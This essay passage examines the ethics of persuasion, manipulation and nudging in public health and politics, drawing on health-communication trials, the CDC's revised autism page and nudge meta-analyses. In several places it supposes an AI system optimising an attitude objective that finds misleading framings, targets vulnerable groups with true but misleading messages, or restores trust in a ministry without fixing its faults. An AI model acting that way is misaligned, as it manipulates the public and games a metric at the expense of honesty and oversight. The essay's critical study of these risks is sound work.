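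The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view in 1874. He argued that an act that would be wrong if done openly might be right if done in comparative secrecy. An occasional lie might do good, for instance, but if everyone knew that such lies were permissible, people would become less reluctant to lie. A health ministry could likewise reason that a slanted message saves lives as long as nobody finds out that ministries do this. But the ministry may be wrong about the benefits, and secrecy prevents everyone else from correcting it.

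A more practical difficulty is that the result depends on the wording of the maxim. The police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can publicly defend the general practice of surprise raids. For attitude objectives, the risk is that the wording will be too general. Almost any operator could defend "we promote public health", but few could defend "we mention the side effect last because nervous parents will have stopped reading". The condition is useful only if the operator has to describe the tactic, which may be impossible if the system found it by trial and error.

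Noggle reports William Gorton's argument that journalists and fact-checkers lack the time to monitor messages that go only to small, carefully chosen groups. The source of a message may also be hidden, so readers can't ask the people behind it to defend it. Pham and colleagues describe how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, ran American-looking pages such as "Blacktivist" and "Secured Borders" for opposing audiences.

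### The average can hide who was misled

Christiano writes that an act's effect depends on the condition of the person it affects, so "acts do not in themselves manipulate people." An online bookshop's recommendations give a well-read scholar a few harmless hints. A similar system that recommended expensive treatments to a frightened patient with little medical knowledge and no time could almost determine the patient's choice.

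In a population, both kinds of recipient contribute to the same average. Suppose a health authority truthfully tells 1,000 people that millions have had a vaccine without serious problems. But 100 of the 1,000 are severely allergic to one of its ingredients, so the vaccine is dangerous for them. The survey asks each person whether the vaccine is safe for people like them.

| Group | "Safe" before | "Safe" after | Correct answer |
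|---|---|---|---|
| 900 people without the allergy | 450 | 540 | Safe |
| 100 people with the allergy | 40 | 80 | Not safe |
| All 1,000 | 490 (49%) | 620 (62%) | |

The score rises by 13 points. Of the 130 additional positive answers, 90 come from people who are now right and 40 from people whom a true statement has misled. Scoring accuracy instead would not reveal the problem, because the number of correct answers also rises, from 510 to 560. The message also raises positive answers by 40 points among people with allergies, compared with 10 points among everyone else. A system that could choose a different message for each group would therefore have more reason to send this one to the people with allergies. Separate results for the two groups would reveal the problem, but only if someone had asked about allergies.

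Some groups are also more vulnerable to political messages than others. Christiano illustrates this with a simple model that goes back to the economist Anthony Downs. Most people have little time for politics, so they depend on "free information" that they pick up at school, at work and from friends. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, and they mostly talk to other employers. Employees in routine jobs without a union pick up much less, and so do their friends. These employees have had less practice at telling a good political message from a bad one, though they are no less intelligent. Christiano calls the argument "extremely speculative", although it draws on studies which found that union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs.

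### Opinion as a check on power

In a democracy, public opinion gives governments their authority and allows voters to remove them. Noggle reviews several arguments that manipulation damages this arrangement. James Fishkin objects that manipulation distorts the public will for political advantage. Assaf Sharon goes further, arguing that the judgements of manipulated citizens "express no independent will". On Sharon's view, the main problem is that these voters have not really made a judgement at all, rather than that they choose badly. Noggle adds that governing elites may end up moulding the public opinion they are supposed to answer to.

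Robert Goodin's influential definition of political manipulation, in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), is power exercised deceptively and against people's "putative will", meaning what they would have chosen without the interference. A randomised control group gives an estimate of this for a whole population. In the election example, A would have won without the interference. Honest arguments could also have changed that result, so the charge of manipulation depends on the deception. Noggle doubts that manipulation always requires deception. Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, is a standard example of manipulation, but it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

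Christiano's argument rests on political equality, the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective power over their society. Sending messages to millions of people costs a lot of money, so richer people with their own interests tend to pay for it. If the recipients are also the people least equipped to evaluate the messages, one group gains power over collective decisions at the expense of another. Christiano therefore favors funding a wider range of senders and strengthening the recipients through better schools, unions and more democratic workplaces.

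The case against engineering public opinion is strongest when an institution tries to change what people think of it. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to maximise the share of people who trust the ministry. Falling trust is normally a sign to voters and legislators that something has gone wrong. If the system can restore trust through better advertising, they lose that sign even though the problem hasn't been fixed. Public authorisation is then a poor substitute for consent, because the ministry has influenced the public that is supposed to authorise it. Such an objective is plausible, since the vaccine surveys included a question about whether the advertiser was a reliable source.

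Trust in institutions is valuable. Pham and colleagues argue that bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health can only do their work if the public trusts them, and that people who spread misinformation about them do real damage. But they also say these bodies earn trust through a long record of competence. If a ministry publishes its errors and lets outsiders inspect its work, trust may rise as a result. A successful slogan could produce the same rise, so we can't tell from the trust figure alone which one caused it.

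Fishkin's remedy is more deliberation among citizens. Sharon replies that people may bring manipulated opinions into the discussion, and that discussion gives manipulators another opportunity. The same concern applies to *DeliberationBench*, which relies on deliberative polls.

### If nobody is harmed, who is wronged?

Someone who defends mass influence might object that a message wrongs none of its recipients if it hardly affects each of them. On this view, the message cannot wrong the group either, because a group consists of its members.

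This is partly a mistake about averages, because a small average change does not show that the effect on each person was small. A gain of 0.55 points means that a few people changed their answers, not that everyone's views shifted by half a per cent. Some of those people may have been about to change their answers anyway.

Pham and colleagues accept that most recipients keep their autonomy. Seeing the Internet Research Agency's content on Facebook, for example, did not incapacitate the roughly 126 million people exposed to it. But they argue that manipulation can be "emergent", meaning that a group is manipulated in a way that cannot be reduced to the manipulation of particular members. To define this, they extend Klenk's indifference account from individuals to groups. They argue that a young Trinidadian might sincerely endorse the decision not to vote, but that young voters as a group could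 not, because the campaign that encouraged it ignored the group's interest in voting.

Pham and colleagues allow a more modest reading of their account, on which only individuals matter morally but some of their interests are collective, such as being able to trust one another enough to act together. This is easier to accept than the idea, which may seem odd, that a group has a point of view of its own. Their account still has the same problems as Klenk's. The organisers of an honest turnout drive also contact many people to get a few to vote, so whether the drive is manipulative depends on whether they disregard people's reasons, which is often hard to establish.

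Christiano argues that if a few people can steer a collective decision by exploiting others' lack of information, every citizen left with less influence has a complaint, including those who never saw a message. This argument doesn't depend on groups having minds, and it seems to me the best answer to the objection. But it also covers more than manipulation, since a billionaire who paid for scrupulously honest advertising would have unequal influence too.

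### Four kinds of attitude

These problems do not affect every attitude equally. It helps to sort attitudes by what could show that a change was an improvement.

| Kind of attitude | Example | What could show that a change was an improvement | Main danger at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about well-established facts | Whether a vaccine prevents severe illness | Evidence that outsiders can check | A better average may hide people who were misled |
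| Views on one's own choices | Whether to get vaccinated | The person's own values and circumstances | Nobody can obtain each person's consent |
| Views on contested values | Whether vaccination should be compulsory | No agreed standard, so citizens have to settle the matter as equals | A small shift may decide the matter for everyone |
| Attitudes towards the influencer itself | Whether the health ministry deserves trust | The influencer's record, as judged by others | The influencer weakens a check on its own power |

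The vaccine surveys mixed three of these kinds. The question about effectiveness concerned a factual matter, the one about willingness concerned a person's own choice, and the one about a trustworthy source concerned the advertiser.

Some questions are of more than one kind. For example, whether a ministry reported side effects honestly is a question of fact that an investigator might settle. But the answer also determines how much people should trust the ministry, so the ministry is badly placed to decide which answer counts as well established.

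## May a health authority persuade rather than inform?

Health authorities ask people to get vaccinated, attend cancer screening, drink less and stop smoking. Sometimes they set out the evidence and leave the decision to the reader. Often they use directional communication, which is designed to produce a particular belief or choice. *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "masks save lives", a slogan meant to get people to wear masks rather than to help them judge how well masks work. An attitude objective is directional by definition, since it fixes in advance which answer counts as success. If a health authority may communicate this way for the public's good, an AI system working for that authority might be allowed to do the same.

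### The case for persuasion

Oxman and colleagues think persuasion is easier to justify the more a behaviour affects other people and the greater the risk. Riding a motorcycle is risky, but the risk falls mainly on the rider, and societies that value autonomy usually tolerate it. Someone who goes to a party with an infectious disease endangers the other guests and may add to the load on hospitals.

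People also have limited attention. Most want a clear message they can act on, and many don't want to study the evidence behind every habit that affects their health. Candid information could even widen inequalities, because some people are less likely to receive, understand or be able to use it.

Health authorities also compete with companies for influence. The food industry, for example, already affects what people eat, often without their noticing, so people would still be influenced if an authority stayed neutral. Oxman and colleagues take this point seriously but deny that it entitles authorities to manipulate information or emotions. Authorities already have more freedom than companies in some respects. The US Food and Drug Administration required the makers of the influenza drugs Relenza and Tamiflu to state on the label that the drugs had no proven effect on complications, while the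 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, could still claim that they reduced complications and saved lives.

Most ethicists who have discussed persuasion in public health accept it within limits. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2024) reports that Rossi and Yudell allow it as long as it does not coerce or control people. Oxman and colleagues are stricter. They say that before trying to persuade, an authority should be confident that the benefits outweigh the harms and that most well-informed people would agree with its justification for persuading, which it should also publish.

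The test matters most where the evidence is finely balanced. The benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine clearly outweigh its harms, so a persuasive text about it may differ little from an informative one. For some women, it is unclear whether breast cancer screening does more good than harm, and a text written to fill appointments differs substantially from one written to help them decide.

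But the test has gaps. It covers only the reason for persuading, not the message, so Oxman and colleagues need a separate rule that authorities must not distort the evidence. Because the test relies on what most well-informed people would think, it may also leave out a minority with a good reason to refuse, like the people with a severe allergy in the earlier vaccine example. And an authority that only guesses what well-informed people would think will probably assume they agree with it. Oxman and colleagues partly address this last problem by asking authorities to involve the people affected.

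### Persuasion that looks like information

Brown argues that public-health risk communication should inform people's decisions rather than try to change their behaviour directly. In her fictional example, an agency wants smokers to quit. Its material describes the risks of heart and lung disease, asks smokers to imagine their families watching them struggle to breathe, and lists what else the health service's money could pay for, such as better subsidised school meals. It also shows pictures of diseased lungs beside a statement that most people have now quit.

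Everything in this campaign could be true, and much of it gives smokers a reason to stop. But a reader may wrongly conclude that less smoking will mean better school meals. The pictures and the appeal to family may also make smoking seem worse without giving anyone a more accurate idea of the risk of disease. A defender could reply that vivid material helps people who underestimate the danger. Brown accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks it is hard to design a message that leaves readers in general with the right amount of alarm.

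Brown uses "persuasion" to mean giving reasons selectively to produce a particular belief, decision or action, which distorts the overall picture. Informing means giving an accurate and balanced picture of the evidence as the communicator sees it. This is selective too, since nobody can include everything, but the communicator chooses what the recipient would find relevant, given the recipient's own values. Informing can also include a recommendation. An agency that advises people to stop smoking is still informing them, as long as it has not picked the evidence to make its advice look better.

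These categories omit rational persuasion, which falls between them. A doctor may badly want a patient to quit and still present the evidence fairly, because a fair account is convincing enough. Brown's objection does not apply to this kind of persuasion.

The main objection is to "sneaky" persuasion, which looks like information but gives a one-sided picture. A campaign that shames drink-drivers is at least open about its purpose, but a screening leaflet written in neutral, moderately scientific language with a few numbers leads readers to expect a balance that it may not have.

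Brown explains what is wrong with this using relevance theory, an account of communication by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. Listeners assume that speakers tell them what is relevant. If someone asks about a picnic and hears "it's pouring with rain", they understand that there will be no picnic. Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In a case that Brown takes from another philosopher, a doctor spends a long time on the virtues of assistive technologies and little on their downsides. The patient, Craig, can reasonably infer that the downsides hardly matter. Communication only works if people mostly respect such expectations, so a communicator who exploits them takes unfair advantage of a cooperative practice, and is likely to lose trust if anyone finds out.

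The argument depends on what readers expect. Some may treat a health agency like a used-car salesman and discount what it tells them, which Brown concedes would make the practice less wrong. Judging how much less would require studying readers' expectations. Where expectations differ, Brown thinks communicators should write for readers who expect balance, because misleading them is worse than being honest with readers who expect a sales pitch.

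Brown also leaves room for directional communication in emergencies, particularly when a behaviour could seriously harm third parties. This position is fairly close to that of Oxman and colleagues, and they disagree mostly about cases where only the reader's own health is at stake. Brown thinks persuasion is unlikely to be justified in those cases. Sneaky persuasion is also hard to reconcile with the publicity condition, because it depends on readers mistaking it for balanced information.

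### True figures, false impressions

*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) lists common practices that can mislead, with examples from bodies such as Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and the World Health Organization (WHO).

| Practice | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude neglect | Leaving out the size of a benefit or harm | The NHS recommended cervical screening without giving a woman's chance of benefiting |
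| Denominator neglect | Giving a count without the size of the group | Breast screening "saves around 1300 lives each year in the UK" |
| Outcome swamping | Listing many outcomes without their likelihood | A Mayo Clinic page on obesity named cancers at 13 sites in the body, among many other complications |
| Upper bounds | Giving only the most favourable estimate | Exercise lowers the risk of early death "by up to 30%" |
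| Spurious precision | Using an exact number where others are equally justifiable | Britain advised five portions of fruit and vegetables a day, while Canada drew a higher number from the same WHO report |
| Causation laundering | Presenting a correlation as a cause | The WHO stated that breastfeeding improves IQ, although some of the stronger studies found no effect |
| Blurring "no evidence" | Leaving unclear whether studies found nothing or nobody had looked | In April 2020 the WHO reported "no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected |

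Another practice, mismatched reporting, is to express benefits as relative risks and harms as absolute ones. Brown gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If 4 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug, it prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury for every 1,000 people who take it, even though the figure given for the benefit is 250 times the figure given for the harm.

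Brown and de Barra call these practices potentially *non-honest*, because honesty means not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them, and outsiders can rarely be sure what a communicator intended. Someone who uses mismatched figures to mislead is *paltering*, which means creating a false belief with true statements. Calling exercise a "miracle cure" may be closer to *bullshitting*, which means claiming knowledge without caring whether the claim is true. It may also be *wishful speaking*, which means making a claim on too little evidence because it would do good if others believed it. A health writer may also have innocently copied mismatched reporting from leading medical journals, which used it about a third of the time.

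The case of Anthony Fauci, chief medical adviser to the US president during the pandemic, is clearer. Fauci at first suggested that vaccinating about 60–70% of people would bring the country to herd immunity, when an infection can no longer spread widely. He later acknowledged adjusting his public estimates to what he thought people were "ready to hear". Brown and de Barra think this looks like a noble lie, one told for the greater good, but leave open whether it was justified.

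The obvious safeguard would be to limit a persuading AI system to accurate statements. This truth constraint would have excluded a figure that Fauci did not believe, but it would allow mismatched reporting and several of the practices in the table. Rewarding a system for acceptance would also encourage it to find them, because an offer looks more attractive when its benefit is given as a large number and its harm as a small one.

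### Raising the sense of threat

Frightening messages can be accurate or misleading. On 22 March 2020, the day before Britain announced its first lockdown, behavioural scientists advising the government wrote that the "perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among complacent people, and suggested hard-hitting emotional messages. Critics later accused the government and its advisers of scaring the public into obedience. Members of the advisory group have denied recommending a campaign of fear. The group had given ministers a list of options and had written that emotional messages must also tell people how to reduce the threat.

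Oxman and colleagues say authorities should tell people how serious a situation is without exaggerating it. By that standard, the word "personal" is the hardest part of the British advice to justify. The advisers thought that some people might feel safe because few others like them were dying. A healthy 20-year-old who felt safe was largely right, and the best reason for them to stay at home was the danger to others. A message that made this person feel gravely threatened would have replaced a good reason with a false belief. On Renzo's account, leading people to do the right thing for the wrong reason can be manipulation.

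The same message might have corrected a mistake by a 75-year-old who underestimated the risk. If the target is the average level of perceived threat, both changes count as progress.

### Does openness cost trust?

Officials who play down drawbacks usually worry that candour will put people off and damage confidence in the authorities. The experiments suggest that candour can have one of these effects without the other.

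Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half Danish and half American. They compared vague descriptions of a vaccine with transparent ones that disclosed either good or bad features. The vaccine was hypothetical (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*). A vague text might call it "sufficiently effective", while a transparent negative text might disclose that it was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine.

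In these experiments, openness about the vaccine's bad features lowered acceptance of it but raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen describes the hesitancy that follows honest reporting of bad news as "reason-based", and points out that authorities can still explain why vaccination may be advisable. Some people will understand the evidence and still decline vaccination, which is known as informed refusal.

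*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised trials of real official messages in Britain. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated adults read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. The persuasive text, adapted from the NHS website, described the vaccines simply as "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without their frequency. The balanced text added trial results, the frequency of side effects and the range of efficacy estimates. It also stated that nobody knew how long protection would last, and corrected common rumours. In the second trial, 1,034 adults read a persuasive or balanced text about building a nuclear power station. Participants rated how trustworthy they found the information and its unnamed producers on a scale from 1 to 7.

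| Trial and rating | Persuasive text | Balanced text | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: information | 5.28 | 5.39 | No |
| Vaccines: producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | No |
| Nuclear power: information | 4.70 | 4.92 | Yes |
| Nuclear power: producers | 4.35 | 4.63 | Yes |

On average, people trusted the balanced text at least as much as the persuasive one, and those who started with negative views of vaccines or nuclear power trusted it more. Only the most enthusiastic supporters of vaccination, about 14% of the vaccine sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. This is encouraging because official campaigns most need to reach sceptics, but the differences were small.

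Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between the texts, but support for the power station was higher after the persuasive text, even though readers trusted that text less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised it or the balanced text lowered it. Either way, a system rewarded for support would have chosen the less trusted text. The gap in support might also be wider if an optimiser wrote the messages, since the persuasive texts came from existing official material and nobody had tuned them for maximum effect.

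Some benefits of being open about uncertainty appear only later. Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, and showed some of them a range of uncertainty around it. The range did not significantly reduce belief in the estimate or willingness to be vaccinated. When participants then received new data that were worse than the estimate but within the range, those who had seen the range reacted less negatively. A campaign that polls people soon after an advertisement, as Meta did in the vaccine study, would not detect this benefit.

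Evidence from the pandemic of longer-term damage is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% reported that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that key information had been missing. The survey relied on the recollections of people who already had doubts, so it cannot establish what caused their scepticism.

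### When the authority changes its position

Health authorities sometimes must change their advice when the evidence changes. Oxman and colleagues expect the public to accept such a change more readily if the authority was open about its uncertainty from the start. Recent US vaccine policy raises a different problem, because the official position changed without new evidence to justify it.

The CDC's website used to state that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, in wording quoted by Good Morning America. On 19 November 2025, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, the agency replaced the page. The new version stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*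 points out, however, that many rigorous studies had found no link.

The CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but still asserted that the old claim was not evidence-based, according to *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026). On 10 August, President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. The order does not directly mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. A week later, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

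On its revised page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC wrote that federal health agencies had spread the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". This amounts to accusing them of directional communication, a charge borrowed from the case against persuasion. But a statement meant to persuade can still be well supported. Research also cannot fully meet the standard implied by "not ruled out", because studies cannot exclude every possible effect, however small or rare. Brown and de Barra mostly criticise health communicators for understating uncertainty, whereas the CDC overstated it on the new page, in the same sober tone that leads readers to expect a balanced account.

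For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 US adults the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more prone to conspiratorial reasoning, as CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports, and the effects were similar across political affiliations. Many people may have been open to influence because they had no firm view. KFF, a health-policy organisation, reported in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had been proven to cause autism, but that most people were uncertain about it.

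At first sight this contradicts the finding that openness about uncertainty does not reduce trust. However, the balanced texts in the British trials described real limits of the evidence, mostly with numbers. The CDC page raised an unquantified doubt against strong evidence, and it accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, which could lower trust in those authorities by itself. Böhm's team does not object to openness, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), but wants authorities to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. (Some loss of trust in an agency that publishes a misleading page is also a reasonable response.)

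Suppose that in early 2025 the government had told an AI system to raise the share of adults whose view on vaccines and autism matched the CDC's. Imagine that 70% believed there was no link and 30% thought a link remained possible. On 18 November the system's score would have been 70%. A day later, after the CDC changed its position, the score would have been 30%, even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Under the same instructions, the system would have started trying to spread the doubts it had spent months trying to remove.

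Preventing the system from ever changing its original answer would have worked better in this case, but it would also stop the system from accepting genuine corrections. When concerns arose about very rare but potentially fatal blood clots after the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, such a system would have kept repeating its first description of the vaccines' safety.

Public authorisation does not solve the problem either. An elected administration made the change at the CDC, and voters can hold it responsible. That gives the administration some claim to decide which vaccines the government recommends, but it has no bearing on whether vaccines cause autism. An attitude objective about a factual question must therefore be based on the evidence, and an official position is only a fallible guide to what the evidence shows.

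Böhm's team recommends that authorities document new messages openly, align them with existing evidence and, where possible, test them before release. An operator could go further and suspend an AI campaign whenever the official answer changes, until independent reviewers have established what evidence prompted the change. The reviewers would need to come from outside the responsible department. In the American case, Kennedy's department oversees the CDC and also runs the research into the causes of autism. Helen Tager-Flusberg, the psychologist who leads the Coalition of Autism Scientists, described that research to Seitz and Armour as "as opaque as it could possibly be".

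## When is a nudge manipulative?

A health authority that wants more people to get a flu vaccine can book appointments for them without trying to change their opinions. The booking is a nudge because patients remain free to cancel or ignore it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the concept, which covers such different techniques that a single verdict on all nudges would not be very useful.

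### How nudges work

| Mechanism | Example | Does it work through reasoning? | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A calorie label | Yes, if people understand it | A belief, and perhaps a choice |
| Reminder | A message about a dental check-up | Partly; it brings back an intention the person may already have | Usually only behaviour |
| Default | Organ donation unless someone opts out | Partly or not at all | Usually only the outcome |
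| Framing | "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality" | Partly; the patient deliberates, but the wording affects how the risk feels | The impression of a risk, and perhaps a choice |
| Social norm | A hotel sign telling guests that earlier guests reused their towels | Partly; other people's behaviour can be evidence or pressure | A belief about others, and perhaps a choice |
| Placement | Healthy food at eye level | Mostly not; it works through attention and effort | Usually only a choice |

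Even information can steer people by what it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste.

Defaults are hard to classify because they work in several ways. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, list inertia, implicit recommendation and social norms among the explanations. An employee who stays in a pension plan because the employer probably chose it sensibly is reasoning from evidence, while one who never opened the letter is not. Both count equally towards the enrolment rate. (Strictly speaking, the flu appointment is not a default, because a patient who does nothing stays unvaccinated.)

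A default can change what millions of people do without changing their views. An AI system with an attitude objective would therefore get more use out of information, framing and social norms. It could also nudge people as they answer the survey, for example by listing "very safe" first.

### Unavoidable influence

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging on four grounds in *Nudge* (2008). First, choices have to be presented somehow, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Second, opting out takes little effort or money. Third, the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Fourth, a government should use only nudges it would be willing to defend in public, which is a version of the publicity condition.

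The point about unavoidability is correct, but it does not justify any particular nudge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for the interview. Jones can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

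Similarly, something has to go at eye level, but the manager does not have to choose it for its effect on what people eat. The manager could put the most popular dishes there or change the order every day. The Jones example shows that putting fruit at eye level needs a justification other than the fact that something has to go there, such as customers' own wish to eat better. It does not show that putting fruit there is wrong, because Jones harms his rival for his own benefit.

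This also applies to a surgeon who gives both the survival and the mortality figure and must start with one of them. Any remaining influence can be excused as unavoidable, like ordinary jostling on a train, if the surgeon picks the order that patients understand best, but not if the surgeon picks the order that gets the most signatures.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Under this standard, an official who thinks people eat too much sugar needs some reason to believe that those people would agree before acting on that view. In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) gives a practical argument for deferring to people in this way: they usually know things about their own lives that outsiders do not.

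Some evidence suggests that nudges mostly help people get what they already want. In a realistic food-choice experiment, *The role of attention and health goals in nudging healthy food choice* found that the nudge worked only on people whose goals matched it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, describes a similar finding from other research.

But the standard leaves open when people should judge the nudge. An employee enrolled in plan A by default may come to like it, but might have liked plan B just as much had that been the default, in which case later approval would justify either choice.

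The problem is worse when a nudge targets an attitude. Suppose a system raises support for a policy from 40% to 60%. Most people may now be glad that support rose, but they are judging by attitudes the system produced. A fairer test would use the goals people had beforehand, or what they would conclude after hearing the best arguments on each side. Under either test, some changes an operator might want would probably fail.

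The standard also gives little guidance on nudges that mainly benefit other people, such as presumed consent to organ donation. Those need a justification based on the interests of the people they help.

### How easy is it to resist?

In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges that exploit flaws in how people decide, because these nudges can reduce people's control over their own evaluations even when they leave every option open. They do not have this objection to rational persuasion.

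T. M. Wilkinson connects this worry to manipulation in *Nudging and Manipulation* (2013). In his view, manipulators intentionally pervert the way someone makes a decision. An influence can be manipulative even if the person can opt out, because it may be what stops them from doing so. Wilkinson does allow for consent, as when someone who knows they put off saving asks their employer to exploit their inertia.

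Yashar Saghai offers a stricter version of the cheap-exit condition in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge* (2013). An influence is *easily resistible* if the person:

- is able to become aware of it,
- is able to hold back the response it triggers, and
- is in circumstances where doing so takes little effort.

Eye-level fruit is probably easy to resist, in Saghai's sense, for a customer who has time to look around. A pre-ticked box on page nine of a contract probably isn't, although it is easy to untick. The survival figure is a harder case. A patient can resist the wording by working out the mortality figure, but a frightened patient may not think of it. Making a nudge easy to avoid, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, is therefore simpler than making it easy to resist in Saghai's.

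Saghai's test is useful because it depends on the person's actual situation, but it determines only whether a nudge is controlling. A leaflet can be misleading even if it is easy to throw away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

### Does disclosure weaken a nudge?

Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If so, a government would have to choose between being open and being effective. Bovens also thought that people should be able to spot each nudge, and that announcing a general policy was not enough. If a government announced that it uses subliminal images, for example, viewers would still be unable to notice them.

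Experimenters have tested the first claim by adding a message that discloses the nudge. Bruns and colleagues combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges had more influence on behaviour than covert ones. Disclosure had no detectable effect on outcomes such as people's perceptions and intentions. The advantage for disclosed nudges disappeared in the few studies that also included a group with no nudge, so it is safer to conclude only that disclosure does not seem to weaken nudges.

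Even that conclusion mainly concerns defaults, which accounted for 88% of the comparisons. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory, often with little at stake. Participants who know about a default may keep it because they don't care about the outcome. There is much less evidence on whether a surgeon's framing would still affect patients' choices after an explanation of how framing works.

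A nudge that works just as well after people are told about it does not depend on secrecy. This helps answer the objection that its influence is hidden, but it does not rule out other forms of manipulation, since nagging also works in the open.

Bruns and colleagues report that solid majorities of Europeans and Americans support nudges, and that overt nudges are more popular than covert ones. When Lucia Reisch and Sunstein surveyed six European countries for *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), calorie labels were popular, while subliminal cinema advertisements and automatic charitable donations had much less support. Approval partly reflects what people think of the goal. David Tannenbaum and colleagues found in 2017 that people viewed the same kind of nudge more favourably when the example served a policy they liked.

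### How much do nudges change?

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.43 in the corrected data. On an IQ test, 0.43 would be about six and a half points. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish successful trials than failed ones, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that tries to correct for this.

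| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Evidence on the corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, including framing and social norms | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strong evidence for zero |
| Structure, including defaults and placement | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| Assistance, including reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderate evidence for zero |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |

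The paper's title overstates its results. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average effect was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They also note that some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the correction for assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. About 91% of the observed effects were positive, so under that assumption an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. But most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot, which would require far fewer unpublished failures. The published data cannot show which explanation is right.

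The average may not mean much anyway. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked up the largest effect on food choices in the data. It came from a study in which a cafeteria served 50% more pasta on some days and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, one of the study's researchers, told Simmons and his colleagues that it had not involved a nudge.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided leaving out unpublished failures by obtaining every trial from two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. Their main analysis covered 126 trials with more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up, such as the share of people getting a vaccine or re-enrolling in a savings plan, by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 published academic trials, the average was 8.7 points.

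The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006 in the government trials. Small trials need a large effect, or luck, to reach statistical significance. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result had only about a one-in-ten chance of being published, and correcting for this reduces the academic average to 3.2 points. The nudges also differed, with government units relying more on letters and emails. The comparison left out defaults, which tend to have larger effects.

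Later work has not settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and found an average effect of 0.27. One method of correcting for bias left this almost unchanged, while another reduced it to about zero. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) included incentives and training as well as nudges, and its average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. It seems fairly safe to expect small effects from a typical letter or reminder and larger ones from some defaults.

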